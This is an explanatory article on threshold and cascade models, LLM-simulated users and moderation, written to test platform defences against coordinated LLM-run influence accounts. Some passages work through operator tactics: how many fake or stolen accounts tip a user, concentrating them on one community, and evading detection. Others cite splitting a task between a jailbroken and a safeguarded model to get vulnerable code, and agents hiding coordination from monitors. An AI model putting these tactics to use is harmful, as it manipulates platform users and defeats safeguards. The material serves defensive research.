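# Simulating Information Cascades and Moderation to Test Defences Against Accounts Run by Language Models

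## Cascades, moderation and accounts run by language models

Most posts on a social network reach their readers through other users, who pass them on to their own followers. Researchers study this process with agent-based models, which are simulations in which many agents follow their own rules and produce a collective result. The method is older than social media, and a well-known early example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that can write posts and choose actions, can now run accounts both in simulations and on real platforms. Some of the real accounts may belong to influence campaigns. Platforms would like to know which defences work against such accounts before they meet them in large numbers. Simulation is one of the few ways to find out, provided that the simulated users resemble people in the respects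 that matter.

### A post among ten accounts

A social network can be represented as a graph, in which the nodes are accounts and the links show who follows whom. On a platform such as X, links have a direction because one account can follow another without being followed back, and posts travel from an account to its followers. An account's degree is the number of contacts it has, and a hub is an account whose degree is far above the average.

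An example network has ten accounts, numbered 1 to 10, and every link runs both ways. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 all follow one another. Account 3 is also linked to account 4, the hub, which is linked to accounts 5 to 9 as well. Account 10 is linked only to account 9. The average degree is two, and account 4 has a degree of six.

Suppose each account follows a simple threshold rule: it shares a post once at least a third of its contacts have shared it. Account 1 is the seed, the account that starts without any influence from others, and it posts a false story. Account 2 shares the story because one of its two contacts has, and account 3 shares it because one of its three contacts has. Account 4 does not share it because only one of its six contacts has. The information cascade, the chain in which accounts pass on a post after seeing others do so, ends at three accounts.

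A second seed can carry the story further. Account 5, whose only contact is the hub (account 4), now also posts the story at the start. At first the hub sees one sharer among its six contacts and does not share. Once account 3 shares, the hub sees two in six, which meets its threshold of one third, so it shares too. Accounts 6 to 9 follow, then account 10. All ten accounts have now shared the story, which makes this a global cascade. Account 1 alone gets only three shares, including its own, and account 5 alone would have persuaded nobody.

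The result also depends on which agents occupy which positions in the network. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated an echo chamber on a fixed network of LLM agents. They changed which agents sat at the hubs while keeping the number of connections at each position the same. This change alone significantly and consistently shifted their measures of polarization.

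### What a platform can do about it

A moderation intervention is an action a platform takes against harmful spread. To model one, the researcher has to decide whether it changes the post, the feed, the sharing rule or the graph. The table shows five common kinds applied to the example with seeds 1 and 5, where all ten accounts share if the platform does nothing.

| Intervention | What changes in the model | Accounts that share |
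|---|---|---|
| Removal | The platform deletes account 5's post before anyone acts on it | 3 |
| Reduced reach | Each share has an even chance of staying hidden from account 4 | 4 in three runs out of four, otherwise 10 |
| Warning label | Every account waits for half of its contacts instead of a third | 4 |
| Prompt to reconsider | Account 4 sees a message asking it to think again, and holds back | 4 |
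| Account ban | Account 5 and its link disappear from the graph | 3 |

These numbers follow from the graph and the rule. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews field studies of how real people respond, and the findings are mixed. In one study, posts with warning labels drew more engagement than posts without, which is hard to reconcile with the table's assumption. On the forum site Reddit, bans and quarantines (restrictions on access to a whole community) could reduce harm or participation, but could also push the behaviour elsewhere. Many users left or became less toxic after a ban, while smaller groups became more toxic for a time.

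The evidence on reduced reach is unusually good. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names. In the first trial, the filter hid a comment only after someone had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, software scored every post on creation and hid the most toxic, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, what else they read or what they wrote, including how many offensive posts they wrote. This suggests that reduced reach changes what accounts see but not how they behave, as the table assumes. Removal may affect behaviour, however. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which people who were notified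 of a removal became less likely to post similar comments, while filtering had no significant effect. These findings all concern rude individuals, not people running a campaign and looking for a way around the filter.

Platforms also use these measures together and repeatedly, and testing each one separately reveals little about their combined effect. Tessa and colleagues therefore simulate a moderator who observes the state of the platform at every step, predicts the effect of each available action and picks the set that should bring the platform closest to its targets. The moderator tries to minimise Σ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − rⱼ)², where ŝⱼ is the predicted value of some property, such as the amount of harmful content or user activity, rⱼ is its target and wⱼ is the weight the platform gives it. A further penalty discourages harsh responses to minor violations. This moderator did better overall than the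 alternatives, used severe measures more selectively and recovered better from an outside surge of harmful content. The platform still has to choose the weights, however, and the ranking of interventions will differ if it gives weight only to reducing harm rather than also to keeping users active.

### The two roles of a language model

An LLM can play two roles in this kind of simulation. It can run an operator account, which is an account controlled by whoever runs an influence campaign, or it can simulate an ordinary user who reads a feed and decides how to respond. In the example, LLMs might run accounts 1 and 5 as operator accounts and the other eight as ordinary users.

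Operator accounts vary in how autonomous they are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from human-led campaigns that use generative AI. In a swarm, several AI agents keep partly persistent identities, adapt to what happens around them and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. Swarms that revise their own intermediate goals are at the top of the paper's four-level scale.

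*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a typical set-up for the other role. At each of 20 time steps, every agent receives a feed of 40 posts and chooses whether to like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers then alter the feed and observe what changes.

Evidence that a language model performs well in one role, running an account or simulating a user, does not show that it would perform well in the other. An operator account works if its posts look human and people respond to them. A simulated user has to make the decisions a person would make, including under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that current methods mostly reward coherent, in-character text, and that an agent can produce a convincing transcript while following the wrong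 decision process. A model with this weakness would still run an account well, but it would simulate users poorly.

Ye and colleagues found that changing only the format of a persona description could move GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. The description had the same content whether it was a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The same change moved another model's rate by one point. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) reports a subtler problem for what it calls the "substitution thesis", the idea that agents can replace human participants. Agents whose survey answers marked them as opposed to each other and closed to persuasion could still end up agreeing in conversation. Each step looked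 plausible, and the inconsistency showed only when the conversation was compared with the survey answers.

Researchers check simulated users against people. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with 30 separate month-long periods on Voat, a Reddit-like site, using measures that include activity, network structure and toxicity. A simulation could match a site in ordinary times and still get the response to a new intervention wrong, which is why *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares the simulated effect of an intervention with its effect in a human field experiment.

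When an LLM plays the operator, the comparison with people matters less, because a real attacker could use the same model with much the same instructions. The behaviour the researcher observes is therefore close to the real threat. The results are harder to interpret when LLMs play both operators and users. If LLM operators persuade a thousand simulated users, the experiment has shown only that LLMs can persuade LLMs. Odd behaviour among the simulated users is also no reason to think that LLM operators would fail with people.

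### Safe agents, unsafe systems

Operator accounts that work together are part of a wider class of problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate field for this class, called multi-agent security. The paper defines a multi-agent system as one with at least two AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another directly or by changing a shared environment. A social platform is one such environment. Multi-agent security is the study of threats that arise or grow through these interactions, and of the defences, detection methods and governance that could reduce them. It also covers the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of safer protocols and environments, and how agents interact with people and institutions.

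Their central claim is that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems", so nobody can establish that the whole is secure by checking the parts. They cite an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get vulnerable code from a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker model whose safeguards they had broken. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent parts of the task to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one, they succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the weak model was hardly safe and failed alone only because it wasn't capable enough. The ten accounts behave similarly, in that a moderator who examined account 5 by itself would find a post that nobody had shared.

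Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss social platforms only briefly in the paper. They compare swarms of agents to brigading, in which coordinated groups flood voting and moderation systems to amplify or censor content. They also warn that several agents can create an illusion of independent corroboration, and cite psychological research in which people treat correlated signals as independent and give repeated information too much weight.

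They are pessimistic about monitoring because agents can hide their coordination in messages that look harmless even to an observer who reads all of them. The paper therefore recommends limiting what agents can do (through permissions, resources and rules of interaction) as well as trying to detect them. This pessimism is based largely on work about secret messages between models. An influence campaign has to post in public and promote some position, which probably leaves more for a detector to find. They discuss simulation only briefly, saying that existing security tests mostly examine one system at a time and that agent-based models may be necessary as a more tractable way to anticipate problems in larger networks of agents.

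### The swarm threat and the call for simulation

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, give the most specific account of the threat on social platforms. (The two lead authors are different people.) The article, by 22 researchers, appeared in *Science* on 22 January 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memory,
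- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses,
- need minimal human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

The second item makes coordinated accounts harder for existing defences to detect. Detectors generally look for activity too similar across accounts to be chance, and agents that write in different styles at irregular hours give them less evidence. Persistence lets a persona settle into a community and influence it slowly. Adaptation lets the operator try many versions of a message and spread the ones that work.

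The important harm for models of cascades is manufactured agreement, which the article calls "synthetic consensus". The agents plant a story in many separate communities and like the posts that carry it, until a majority appears to hold the view. People then adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, and may share the story themselves. In the ten-account network, the agents would work out whom account 4 listens to and supply the one more sharer it needs to pass the story on.

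Much of this is forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the routes to harm depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. Their main historical case is a weak campaign, the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the cost and slow pace of human labour, limits that AI could remove. They may be right, but if the content mostly reached people who already agreed with it, cheaper accounts would not by themselves change the outcome.

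The article proposes a programme of stress tests as one defence. Researchers would place AI agents in synthetic networks that copy a platform's graph, posting rhythm and recommendation system, and use the resulting traces to recalibrate detectors. Defenders cannot see how a real swarm makes its decisions, so agent-based simulation "may be the only reliable window into how these systems behave". The authors also hope that repeated tests will reveal the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. This second aim is much harder because persuasive power depends on the users being persuaded, who are also simulated, whereas traces for a detector depend mainly on the LLMs running the accounts.

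### Why not test on a live platform?

To measure how a swarm affects a real network, researchers would have to release one among people who had not agreed to take part, and they could not be sure of undoing its effects. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) cites the ethics of large-scale experiments and platforms' restrictions on public data as reasons to simulate social media.

Testing defences raises fewer ethical problems than testing attacks, but only the platform can run an experiment that turns on a filter for half of its users. Grüning and Katsaros observe that most public evidence on such measures comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews with few experimental details. Outside researchers have to rely on data from past moderation decisions. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) collects 25 moderation actions on Reddit and Voat between 2015 and 2023, and the selection depended on which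 data the researchers could obtain. Campaigns discovered on real platforms offer another partial check.

In a simulation, researchers can replay the same period under different conditions, which they cannot do on a real platform. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) pairs every run with a parallel run that differs only in having moderation. Comparing the two isolates the effect of moderation within the simulation. Whether moderation would have the same effect on a real platform depends on how closely the simulated users behave like real ones.

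### Five assumptions about users

Models of cascades have usually made roughly the following assumptions about the people behind the accounts. The assumptions about independence and cost become less reliable when LLMs run the accounts. The other three become doubtful mainly when an LLM simulates the user.

- Users decide independently. Account 4 counts two sharers as two separate judgements. If one operator runs both accounts there is only one judgement, and the count misleads.
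- Thresholds are stable. An account that needs a third of its contacts today will need a third tomorrow, however the researcher words its description. The Prisoner's Dilemma results are a reason to check this for every model and every prompt.
- Attention is limited. People read part of their feed and skip the rest, so posts compete, and a flood of junk can bury something better. An LLM that receives 40 posts can process all of them.
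- Accounts are costly. When people run a campaign by hand, each persona takes labour, which limits the number of seeds and makes a ban hurt. If a new persona costs almost nothing, the ban on account 5 holds only until account 11 appears.
- Users are sensitive to social pressure. People tend to move towards what their contacts do. An operator account can ignore its contacts altogether, and Li and Tao warn that agents with a persona in their prompt may respond to social pressure in unrealistic ways, so a simulated crowd could be much easier to sway than a real one, or much harder.

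## Threshold models of Granovetter and Watts

The ten accounts in the earlier example followed a threshold rule, which sociologists used long before there were feeds to simulate. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains the basic model using a riot. A person's threshold, here the share of the whole crowd that must join first, is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. The costs fall as more people join because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Granovetter meant the model to cover many other decisions with two options, including whether to pass on a rumour. Some people repeat a rumour after hearing it once, and others need to hear it from several people first.

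### One person in a crowd of 100

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0 and will riot without any encouragement, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

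If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The same caution applies to posts, since a false story that stops spreading after one share may have done so only because one easily persuaded reader was missing.

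In the general version, let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or less. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the riot stops growing at about four people in 100. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins.

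This sensitivity depends on people obeying their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the sharp threshold with a probability that rises steeply around it, so that people acted against their threshold about 3% of the time. They also allowed rioters to drop out. They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a bell curve close to the critical point. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. With the small errors, practically every crowd reached full participation within 25 time steps, because somebody always acted early and filled the gap in thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 took ten steps, but crowds of ten remained hard to predict. A platform has far more than 1,000 users, which suggests that one missing person should rarely matter. However,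 each user sees only their own contacts, and a small circle may behave more like the crowd of ten.

### Watts's cascade condition

In Granovetter's model, every rioter can see the whole crowd. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, applied the threshold rule to a network where agents see only their contacts. Watts's model has four steps.

1. Build a random network in which a fraction pₖ of the agents have degree k, and the average degree is z.
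2. Give each agent a threshold φ between 0 and 1.
3. Switch on one agent, or a very small fraction of them, as seeds.
4. Visit the agents in random order. An agent shares if at least a fraction φ of its contacts have shared, and it never goes back. Stop when nobody else will change.

Watts asked when a single seed can set off a global cascade. A large random network with few links per agent has hardly any short loops, so at the start no agent has more than one sharing contact. The story can therefore spread only through agents that one sharing contact can tip, those with 1/k ≥ φ, which Watts calls vulnerable. In the ten-account example, where the threshold was a third, every account except the hub was vulnerable, and the story stopped at the hub.

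Suppose the story travels along a randomly chosen link. An agent with twice as many links is twice as likely to be at the end of it, so the agent it reaches has degree k with probability k pₖ / z. If that agent is vulnerable, it sends the story on along its other k − 1 links. The average number of onward links is therefore the sum of (k − 1) k pₖ / z over the vulnerable agents, and the cascade can keep growing only if this number exceeds 1. Multiplying both sides by z gives Watts's cascade condition:

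Σ k(k − 1) pₖ > z, counting only vulnerable agents.

If agents of the same degree have different thresholds, each term is multiplied by the proportion of them that are vulnerable.

As an example, take a network in which any two agents are linked with the same small probability, and give everyone a threshold of 0.18. One sharing contact out of five is 0.20, which is enough, but one out of six is 0.17, which isn't. Agents of degree 5 or less are therefore vulnerable. Degrees in such a network follow a Poisson distribution, pₖ = e⁻ᶻ zᵏ / k!, and the factor k(k − 1) cancels the first two factors of k!. The sum becomes z² times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3. Dividing by z turns the condition into

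z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1.

With an average degree of 4, the left side is 4 × 0.433, or about 1.73, so one seed can start a global cascade. With an average degree of 8, the left side falls to 8 × 0.042, or about 0.34. About 19% of the agents are still vulnerable, but they are too scattered to pass the story to one another, so a single seed is not enough. The condition holds only for average degrees between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range the network is fragmented, and above it most agents have too many contacts for any single one to persuade them.

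Watts checked this condition with simulations of 10,000 agents and one seed. Cascades occurred in nearly the range it predicts, with some differences because the simulated network was finite. Global cascades usually reached almost every agent in the largest connected group, which contains about 98% of agents when the average degree is 4. They spread this far because the vulnerable agents share first, and the others then see several of their contacts sharing.

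Near the upper end of the range, global cascades become very rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 trials with an average degree of 6.14, the story died quickly in 999 and spread through the whole network in the other. Nothing about the seed in that trial distinguished it from the others beforehand. For a platform, a long run of failed campaigns is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

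Watts also found that global cascades start more easily when thresholds vary more, because some well-connected agents will then have low thresholds. But when the number of links per agent varies more, a random seed is less likely to start a global cascade, because the agents that one contact can tip then tend to have few links to pass the story on through.

### Simple and complex contagion

Threshold models assume that the second or third contact to share can matter more to an agent than the first, whereas models borrowed from epidemiology usually assume that it doesn't. In the independent cascade model, each agent that shares gets one chance to persuade each of its contacts, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what other agents have done. One exposure can therefore be enough, as with a virus, and researchers call such spread simple contagion. They call it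 complex contagion when an agent usually needs several contacts to share before it acts.

A response function, written F(m, k), covers both cases. It gives the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have shared. Porter and Gleeson (2014), in *Dynamical Systems on Networks*, give the main forms:

| Model | Response function F(m, k) | What matters to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade | 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ | Each exposure separately |
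| Watts | 1 if m/k ≥ φ, otherwise 0 | The fraction of contacts sharing |
| Centola and Macy | 1 if m ≥ R, otherwise 0 | The number of contacts sharing |

With p = 0.1, one exposure persuades an agent 10% of the time, two persuade it 19% of the time and five 41%. Each further exposure adds slightly less than the one before. Under a threshold rule, exposures have no effect until they reach the threshold, when the agent is persuaded.

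Damon Centola and Michael Macy developed the idea of complex contagion in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). Sociologists had long valued ties between distant groups, or long ties, because news crosses them quickly. Centola and Macy pointed out that a single long tie brings only one exposure, which is enough to spread news but not to persuade people who want to see several others act first. Complex contagion needs several ties between the same two groups, or groups whose members share many contacts.

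Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". Some communities were clustered, so a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies. Others had the same number of people and buddies per person, but random links. One person started each trial, and whenever somebody registered for a health forum, their buddies received a message about it. On average, 54% of people in the clustered communities registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread about four times as fast. Simple contagion would normally give the opposite result, because random links reach new people sooner. People who received messages about more than one buddy were also more likely to register.

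The experiment is good evidence for complex contagion in that setting, since people were assigned at random to each kind of community. It is less clear whether complex contagion applies to sharing posts. Registering for a forum takes some effort, while reposting takes one click, and Watts justified thresholds partly by the cost of many decisions. Porter and Gleeson note that some studies have found ideas spreading much like an epidemic. A joke and a call to join a protest probably spread by different rules, even among the same users.

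A second experiment is closer to an influence campaign, because some participants were working for the researchers. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, people met in pairs, saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name, and were paid if they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different one. When confederates made up less than 25% of the group, the old name survived, and on average only about 6% of the other members took up the new one. At 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the other members switched. In one case, a single confederate was the difference between the old name surviving and the new one taking over.

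If the same figure applied to a forum of 20 people, an operator would need to add seven accounts (7 out of 27), because six (6 out of 26) would be too few. But the theory behind the experiment predicts that the tipping point changes with the setting, for example with how many past encounters people take into account. The players also earned money only by agreeing with each other, which gave them a strong reason to follow a growing minority. A user deciding whether to repost a story usually has no such reason.

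### How many operator accounts tip a user

A threshold model can be used to calculate exactly how many coordinated accounts it takes to make one person share a story. Suppose a user has a threshold of 0.18 and 20 contacts, none of whom have shared the story. An operator then adds accounts that share it to the user's feed. With four of these accounts, the fraction sharing is 4/24, or about 0.17, so the user does not share. A fifth raises the fraction to 5/25, or 0.20, and the user shares.

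More generally, if m of the user's k contacts are already sharing, the operator needs a accounts such that (m + a) / (k + a) ≥ φ. Rearranging gives

a ≥ (φk − m) / (1 − φ).

Each genuine sharer therefore reduces the number of accounts the operator needs by slightly more than one. If two of the 20 contacts have already shared, two operator accounts are enough (4/22). The operator needs more accounts for users with more contacts, and would need 44 for a user with 200 contacts and no sharers among them.

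Adding an account that shares raises the user's total number of contacts as well as the number who share, so it can leave a user with a small feed below the threshold. A user with five contacts will share if one of them does (1/5), but not if one new account joins the feed and shares (1/6). An operator can avoid this problem by controlling accounts that the user already follows. Four stolen accounts would make the user with 20 contacts share (4/20), but four new ones would not (4/24).

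If the platform bans one of the five accounts before the user acts, the fraction falls back to 4/24 and the user does not share. With eight accounts, it would have to ban four. Once the user has shared, banning all of the accounts does not reverse this, because agents in Watts's model never stop sharing. How quickly the platform bans accounts may therefore matter more than how many it bans in total.

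Watts's rule assumes that users respond to the fraction of their contacts who share. If they respond to the number instead, as in Centola and Macy's rule, a user with a threshold of four needs four sharers whether they have 20 contacts or 200. Well-connected users would then be no harder to persuade than anyone else, although they can pass the story to many more people. Porter and Gleeson speculate that on Facebook the number of posts about a topic may matter more than the fraction of friends who posted. If they are right, Watts's rule overestimates how hard well-connected users are to persuade.

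### Spreading accounts out or concentrating them

Suppose an operator has ten accounts, each of which can reach one user. Each user has 20 contacts, none of whom have shared. The table compares three ways of placing the accounts, first under simple contagion with p = 0.1 and then under a threshold of 0.18.

| Placement | Expected new sharers, simple contagion | New sharers, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
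| One account for each of ten users | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five accounts for each of two users | 0.82 | 2 |
| All ten accounts for one user | 0.65 | 1 |

Under simple contagion, concentrating the accounts on the same users wastes some of them, since a user who has already decided to share cannot be persuaded again. Under the threshold rule, the best plan is to give each target just enough accounts to meet the threshold before moving on, because accounts spread too thinly to meet any user's threshold are all wasted. A real account can have thousands of followers, so in practice the operator would want the same five accounts to have the same followers.

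Concentration also matters after the first users have shared. Two tipped users who have no contacts in common give each of their contacts only one exposure, and under a high threshold the story stops. If they belong to the same tight group, their exposures add up. An operator who expects complex contagion should therefore take over one community before trying the next, and look for communities with many ties to others. A detector has a better chance of finding coordination if it examines which accounts appear together in the same feeds, because a campaign that spreads its accounts evenly to avoid notice loses much of its effect. This advantage disappears if sharing is mostly simple contagion.

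Under Watts's rule, agents with many contacts are hard to activate but make good seeds. Let S be the fraction of all agents in the largest connected group of vulnerable agents. A seed with k contacts starts a global cascade if at least one of them belongs to that group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. If S is 1%, a seed with four contacts succeeds about 4% of the time and one with 100 contacts about 63% of the time. Stealing or renting one popular account could therefore help an operator more than creating dozens of new ones. This advantage shrinks in networks where everyone has a similar number of contacts.

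### Computing the size of a cascade

Watts's condition applies to a very small seed, while a campaign may control several per cent of the accounts in a community. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, deal with this case. Their method can be used with any response function in which a sharer never stops sharing. It needs three inputs: the fraction of agents that are seeds (ρ₀), the fraction pₖ with each degree k, and the response function F(m, k). It gives ρ, the fraction of agents that have shared by the end:

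ρ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ pₖ Σₘ B(m; k, q) F(m, k)

Here B(m; k, q) is the binomial probability that exactly m of k contacts have shared when each has done so independently with probability q. The final sharers are the seeds plus the remaining agents whose contacts persuaded them. To find the second group, the equation averages an agent's response over every possible degree and number of sharing contacts, weighting each combination by its probability.

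The unknown is q, the probability that a contact has shared before the agent itself does. It comes from a second equation of the same form:

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ (k pₖ / z) Σₘ B(m; k − 1, q) F(m, k)

This equation describes a contact reached by following a link, so it uses the weights k pₖ / z from Watts's argument. It includes only k − 1 of the contact's links because the other leads back to the agent, which has not shared yet. The solution is found by starting with q = ρ₀ and repeatedly substituting q into the right side to get a new q until the value settles. Researchers call this a mean-field theory because it replaces each agent's actual surroundings with an average.

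The model can be solved by hand in the simple case where every agent has exactly four contacts and shares once two of them have. A single seed can never start a cascade, because no agent is vulnerable. If 10% of agents are seeds, q settles at 1/6 and about 22% of agents end up sharing. The critical seed fraction is one ninth, or 11.1%, so with 12% as seeds, everyone shares. An operator could therefore go from reaching 22% of agents to reaching all of them by adding a fifth more accounts, and a moderator who removed a fifth of the enlarged set in time would prevent the full cascade.

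Simulations show the same abrupt change. *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule* (Whitney, 2009) used networks of 4,500 agents with an average of 11.5 contacts each. A single sharing contact was enough to make an agent share the story only if the agent had four contacts or fewer. Watts's theory predicts no global cascades from a small seed in such a network. With about 215 random seeds, a little under 5% of the agents, the story spread across the network in roughly a fifth of the trials. With slightly fewer seeds it never did, and with slightly more it always did. These numbers agree with those from Gleeson and Cahalane's method. Whitney also observed cascades that shrank at each step until they had almost died, then suddenly grew and covered the network. A moderator who stopped watching when the numbers fell would have missed them. The seeds were placed at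 random, so an operator who chose positions carefully might need fewer.

Watts's condition also follows from the equations. When q is close to zero, almost no agent has two sharing contacts, so only F(1, k) matters. Porter and Gleeson show that the second equation makes a tiny q grow when Σ k(k − 1) pₖ F(1, k) > z, which for Watts's rule is exactly the earlier condition.

Porter and Gleeson also tested a cruder, less accurate mean-field theory, which ignores the correlation between an agent's state and those of its contacts. When each agent had four contacts and a threshold of one half, and 5.5% of agents were seeds, it predicted that everyone would share. In their simulations only a small fraction did, and the equations above give about 8%. The better theory still assumes a random network with very few triangles, whereas real social networks have many. This matters for complex contagion,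 which Centola found to depend on clustering. Others have extended the method to some clustered networks, but a direct simulation on the real graph is safer when a campaign targets one tight community.

F(m, k) is useful because researchers can measure it instead of assuming its shape. *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* (2024) uses the same equations with a threshold rule to study failures that spread through a network, and *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses them with responses measured in language models.

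### What the models leave out

The assumption of stable thresholds goes back to Granovetter, who took preferences as given. A real user's threshold may rise after the user is fooled by a coordinated story, or fall after the user sees a story every day for a month. Porter and Gleeson add that the models leave out repeated messages from the same account, so in them an account that posts 50 times has no more influence than one that posts once.

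The models also do not represent what a message says. An agent with a threshold of 0.18 treats a false rumour, a correction and a holiday photograph alike unless the researcher assigns a different threshold to each. A warning label is only an assumed change in the threshold, as it was for the ten accounts, so the model cannot show whether labels work. Thresholds are also hard to estimate from platform data. When several friends share the same story one after another, they may have influenced each other, but Porter and Gleeson point out that they may also have similar tastes or have seen the same news elsewhere. A researcher who mistakes shared tastes for influence will estimate thresholds that are too low and overestimate a campaign's effect.

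Finally, these models fix the seeds before the first step, and nobody revises the plan. In the example with 20 contacts, four operator accounts fail to make the user share, and the calculation ends. A real operator would notice and add a fifth account, replace a banned one, or rewrite the story and try again. The user could also unfollow all the operator's accounts. The number of bans that stops a campaign in these models therefore applies to an operator who does not react.

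## SimSoM and earlier simulations of social bots

Threshold models follow one story at a time, so they leave out competition for attention. On a real platform, a false story has to displace other posts, and an operator can do harm just by filling people's feeds with junk. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents SimSoM, a model of this competition built at Indiana University. SimSoM's operator accounts follow fixed rules and use no language models. But the model treats winning followers, writing appealing posts and posting in volume as separate tactics, and an LLM might help with each to a different degree.

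### How SimSoM works

The simulated users come from a real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts, which Truong and colleagues extracted from tweets posted in June 2017. Every account had shared at least ten links to news sources, at least one of them low-quality, and the researchers excluded accounts that were probably automated. The average account follows about 180 others in the network. Most accounts belong to either a left-leaning or a right-leaning cluster. The researchers chose these unusually political users because such communities are active and vulnerable to misinformation.

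The researchers then add about 500 operator accounts, which follow only one another. The infiltration parameter, γ, is the probability that a user follows a given operator account. At γ = 1%, the average user follows about five of the 500.

The simulation repeats three steps.

1. An agent becomes active. Half of the time it posts a new message.
2. Otherwise, it picks a message from its feed and reshares it. The feed holds only the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows.
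3. The message enters the feeds of the agent's followers and pushes out older ones.

The limit of 15 represents finite attention. Truong and colleagues explain in the supplement to their 2023 preprint that people scrolled roughly that far in about ten million sessions on the blogging site Tumblr.

Each message has a quality, q, and an appeal, a, both between 0 and 1. Quality stands for properties such as accuracy and has no effect on sharing. A user picks message m from the feed with probability

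P(m) = aₘeₘrₘ / Σ aⱼeⱼrⱼ,

where e is the number of times the accounts the user follows have shared the message, r is its recency, which falls as it ages, and the sum covers the whole feed.

In the model, posts from genuine users have high quality, averaging 0.9, but low appeal, averaging about 0.17. The model treats quality and appeal as independent because, in a sample of 110,224 tweets linking to rated news sources, a source's rating correlated only weakly with the number of retweets. Operator posts always have a quality of 0. The deception parameter, φ, is the probability that an operator post also has the maximum appeal of 1. Such a post is about six times as likely to be picked as a typical genuine post of the same age with the same number of shares. Another parameter, θ, represents flooding. An operator account can make a message look popular by sharing it up to 64 times.

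The main outcome measure is the average quality of messages in genuine users' feeds once that average has settled. Truong and colleagues divide it by the average from a matched baseline without operator accounts, so a relative quality of 70% means operators have cut the average by 30%. They also measure two kinds of cascade for each message, one made up of the accounts that reshared it and the other of the accounts that had it in their feed when they became active. None of these measures shows whether anyone believed the message.

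### Infiltration does the most damage

At an infiltration of 10%, with no flooding or extra appeal, relative quality falls below half. The average user then follows about 50 operator accounts and 180 genuine ones, so roughly a fifth of the accounts they follow are operator accounts. Quality falls by more than a fifth, presumably because genuine users reshare the junk and operators can dominate the feeds of people who follow few accounts.

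The other tactics have smaller effects. At 1% infiltration, Truong and colleagues found that relative quality fell to about 70% when every operator post had maximum appeal, and to slightly below 70% when operators shared each message 64 times. Using both tactics together made little further difference. At 10% infiltration, adding either tactic reduced relative quality to 40%, and adding both reduced it to 30%.

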